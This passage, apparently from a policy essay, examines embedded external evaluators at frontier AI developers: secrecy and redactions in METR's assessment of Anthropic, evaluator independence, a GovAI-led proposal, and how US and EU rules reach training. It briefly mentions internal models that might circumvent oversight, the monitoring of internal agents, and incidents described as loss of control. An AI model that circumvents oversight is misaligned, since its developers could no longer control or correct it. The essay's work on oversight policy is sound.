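An evaluator who learns a company's secrets may leak them or take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, logs of what evaluators look at, and a waiting period before they can work for a rival. They note that an employee who can leave for a competitor immediately may be the greater risk. Attackers could also steal secrets from the evaluator. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such incidents strengthen the case for keeping the material on the developer's premises.

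Secrecy also limits what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, under an arrangement that began before the September pledge and is separate from it. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

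His reason is serious, but it leaves readers trusting METR instead of Anthropic. That's an improvement if METR is more independent, and METR did list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Cryptographic commitments could help a little. If an evaluator published hashes of the redacted evidence, a court or a second evaluator could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

Cost seems the weakest objection for a large developer. It has to vet the evaluators and set aside staff time to help them, but it already does much of this for new employees. The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve, because few organisations can do the work and each person placed inside a company is one fewer to test new models elsewhere. Funding for evaluators may be less of a constraint, at least for METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

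Independence is a bigger problem, because the developers choose their evaluators. METR takes no payment for its work, although companies give it free use of their models, some of which it uses for its own research. But Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Mowshowitz has a similar concern about Goodfire, whose role looks to him much like contract work for OpenAI.

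The GovAI-led proposal would set more of the terms in advance. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously inside the company and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The reports would cover at least the monitoring and restriction of internal agents and the alignment of models throughout their lifecycle. A developer that refused a request for information would have to say why. It could redact sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. The proposal deliberately concentrates on risks from the developer's own use of AI and leaves other subjects, such as whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, for later.

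### Which stage the rules reach

Ansari argues that existing rules on computing power use the amount of training to decide which models to regulate, but then regulate the finished model rather than its training. The table shows that, as of December 2026, the main rules for frontier developers start to apply somewhat earlier, before the model is finished.

| Rule | Duties before release | Outside check | Status |
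|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluations at points in development that the developer sets in advance | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary to sign, but a way to comply with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and regular summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Not required, but developers must describe their use of third parties | In force since January 2026 |
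| Illinois' SB 315 | A published framework, including the use of third parties | Independent audit of compliance every year | Audits begin in 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework | State oversight, but no mandatory embedded evaluators | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal safety controls | Independent auditors or evaluators | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |

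The EU code goes furthest into training, since it expects some evaluations before the model is finished. However, it requires external evaluators only for evaluations of the model. A developer can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked early enough but couldn't find qualified evaluators.

The American laws apply to training mainly through the developer's own promises. The Illinois audit will cover compliance with the law's section on frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework that training will stop at certain gates, an auditor would presumably ask for evidence that it did. Without such a promise, the auditor may have nothing about training to check. Reading such promises strictly could even encourage developers to make fewer of them.

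In its compliance document for California and the EU, OpenAI says that risk assessment may take place during development, but the tests it describes as standard come before deployment. The document covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI's requirement of a safety case for research jobs therefore goes beyond the document's commitments, and the company could presumably relax it more easily than those commitments.

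Two provisions of California's law could reveal that a developer did not run an in-loop check. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so an employee who knows that nobody monitored a run can tell the authorities without the company's confirmation. Apollo would need that confirmation before publishing the same account.

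The White House accord has no legal force, but it may have had some effect, since ITPro reports that OpenAI cites it as a reason for its embedded assessments. The same article reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

In a lawsuit, a court can order companies and evaluators to disclose records they agreed to keep confidential. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They warn that developers that volunteer for assessments may therefore face more legal risk than those that refuse. A law requiring every frontier developer to host evaluators and keep its training records would remove the advantage of refusing.
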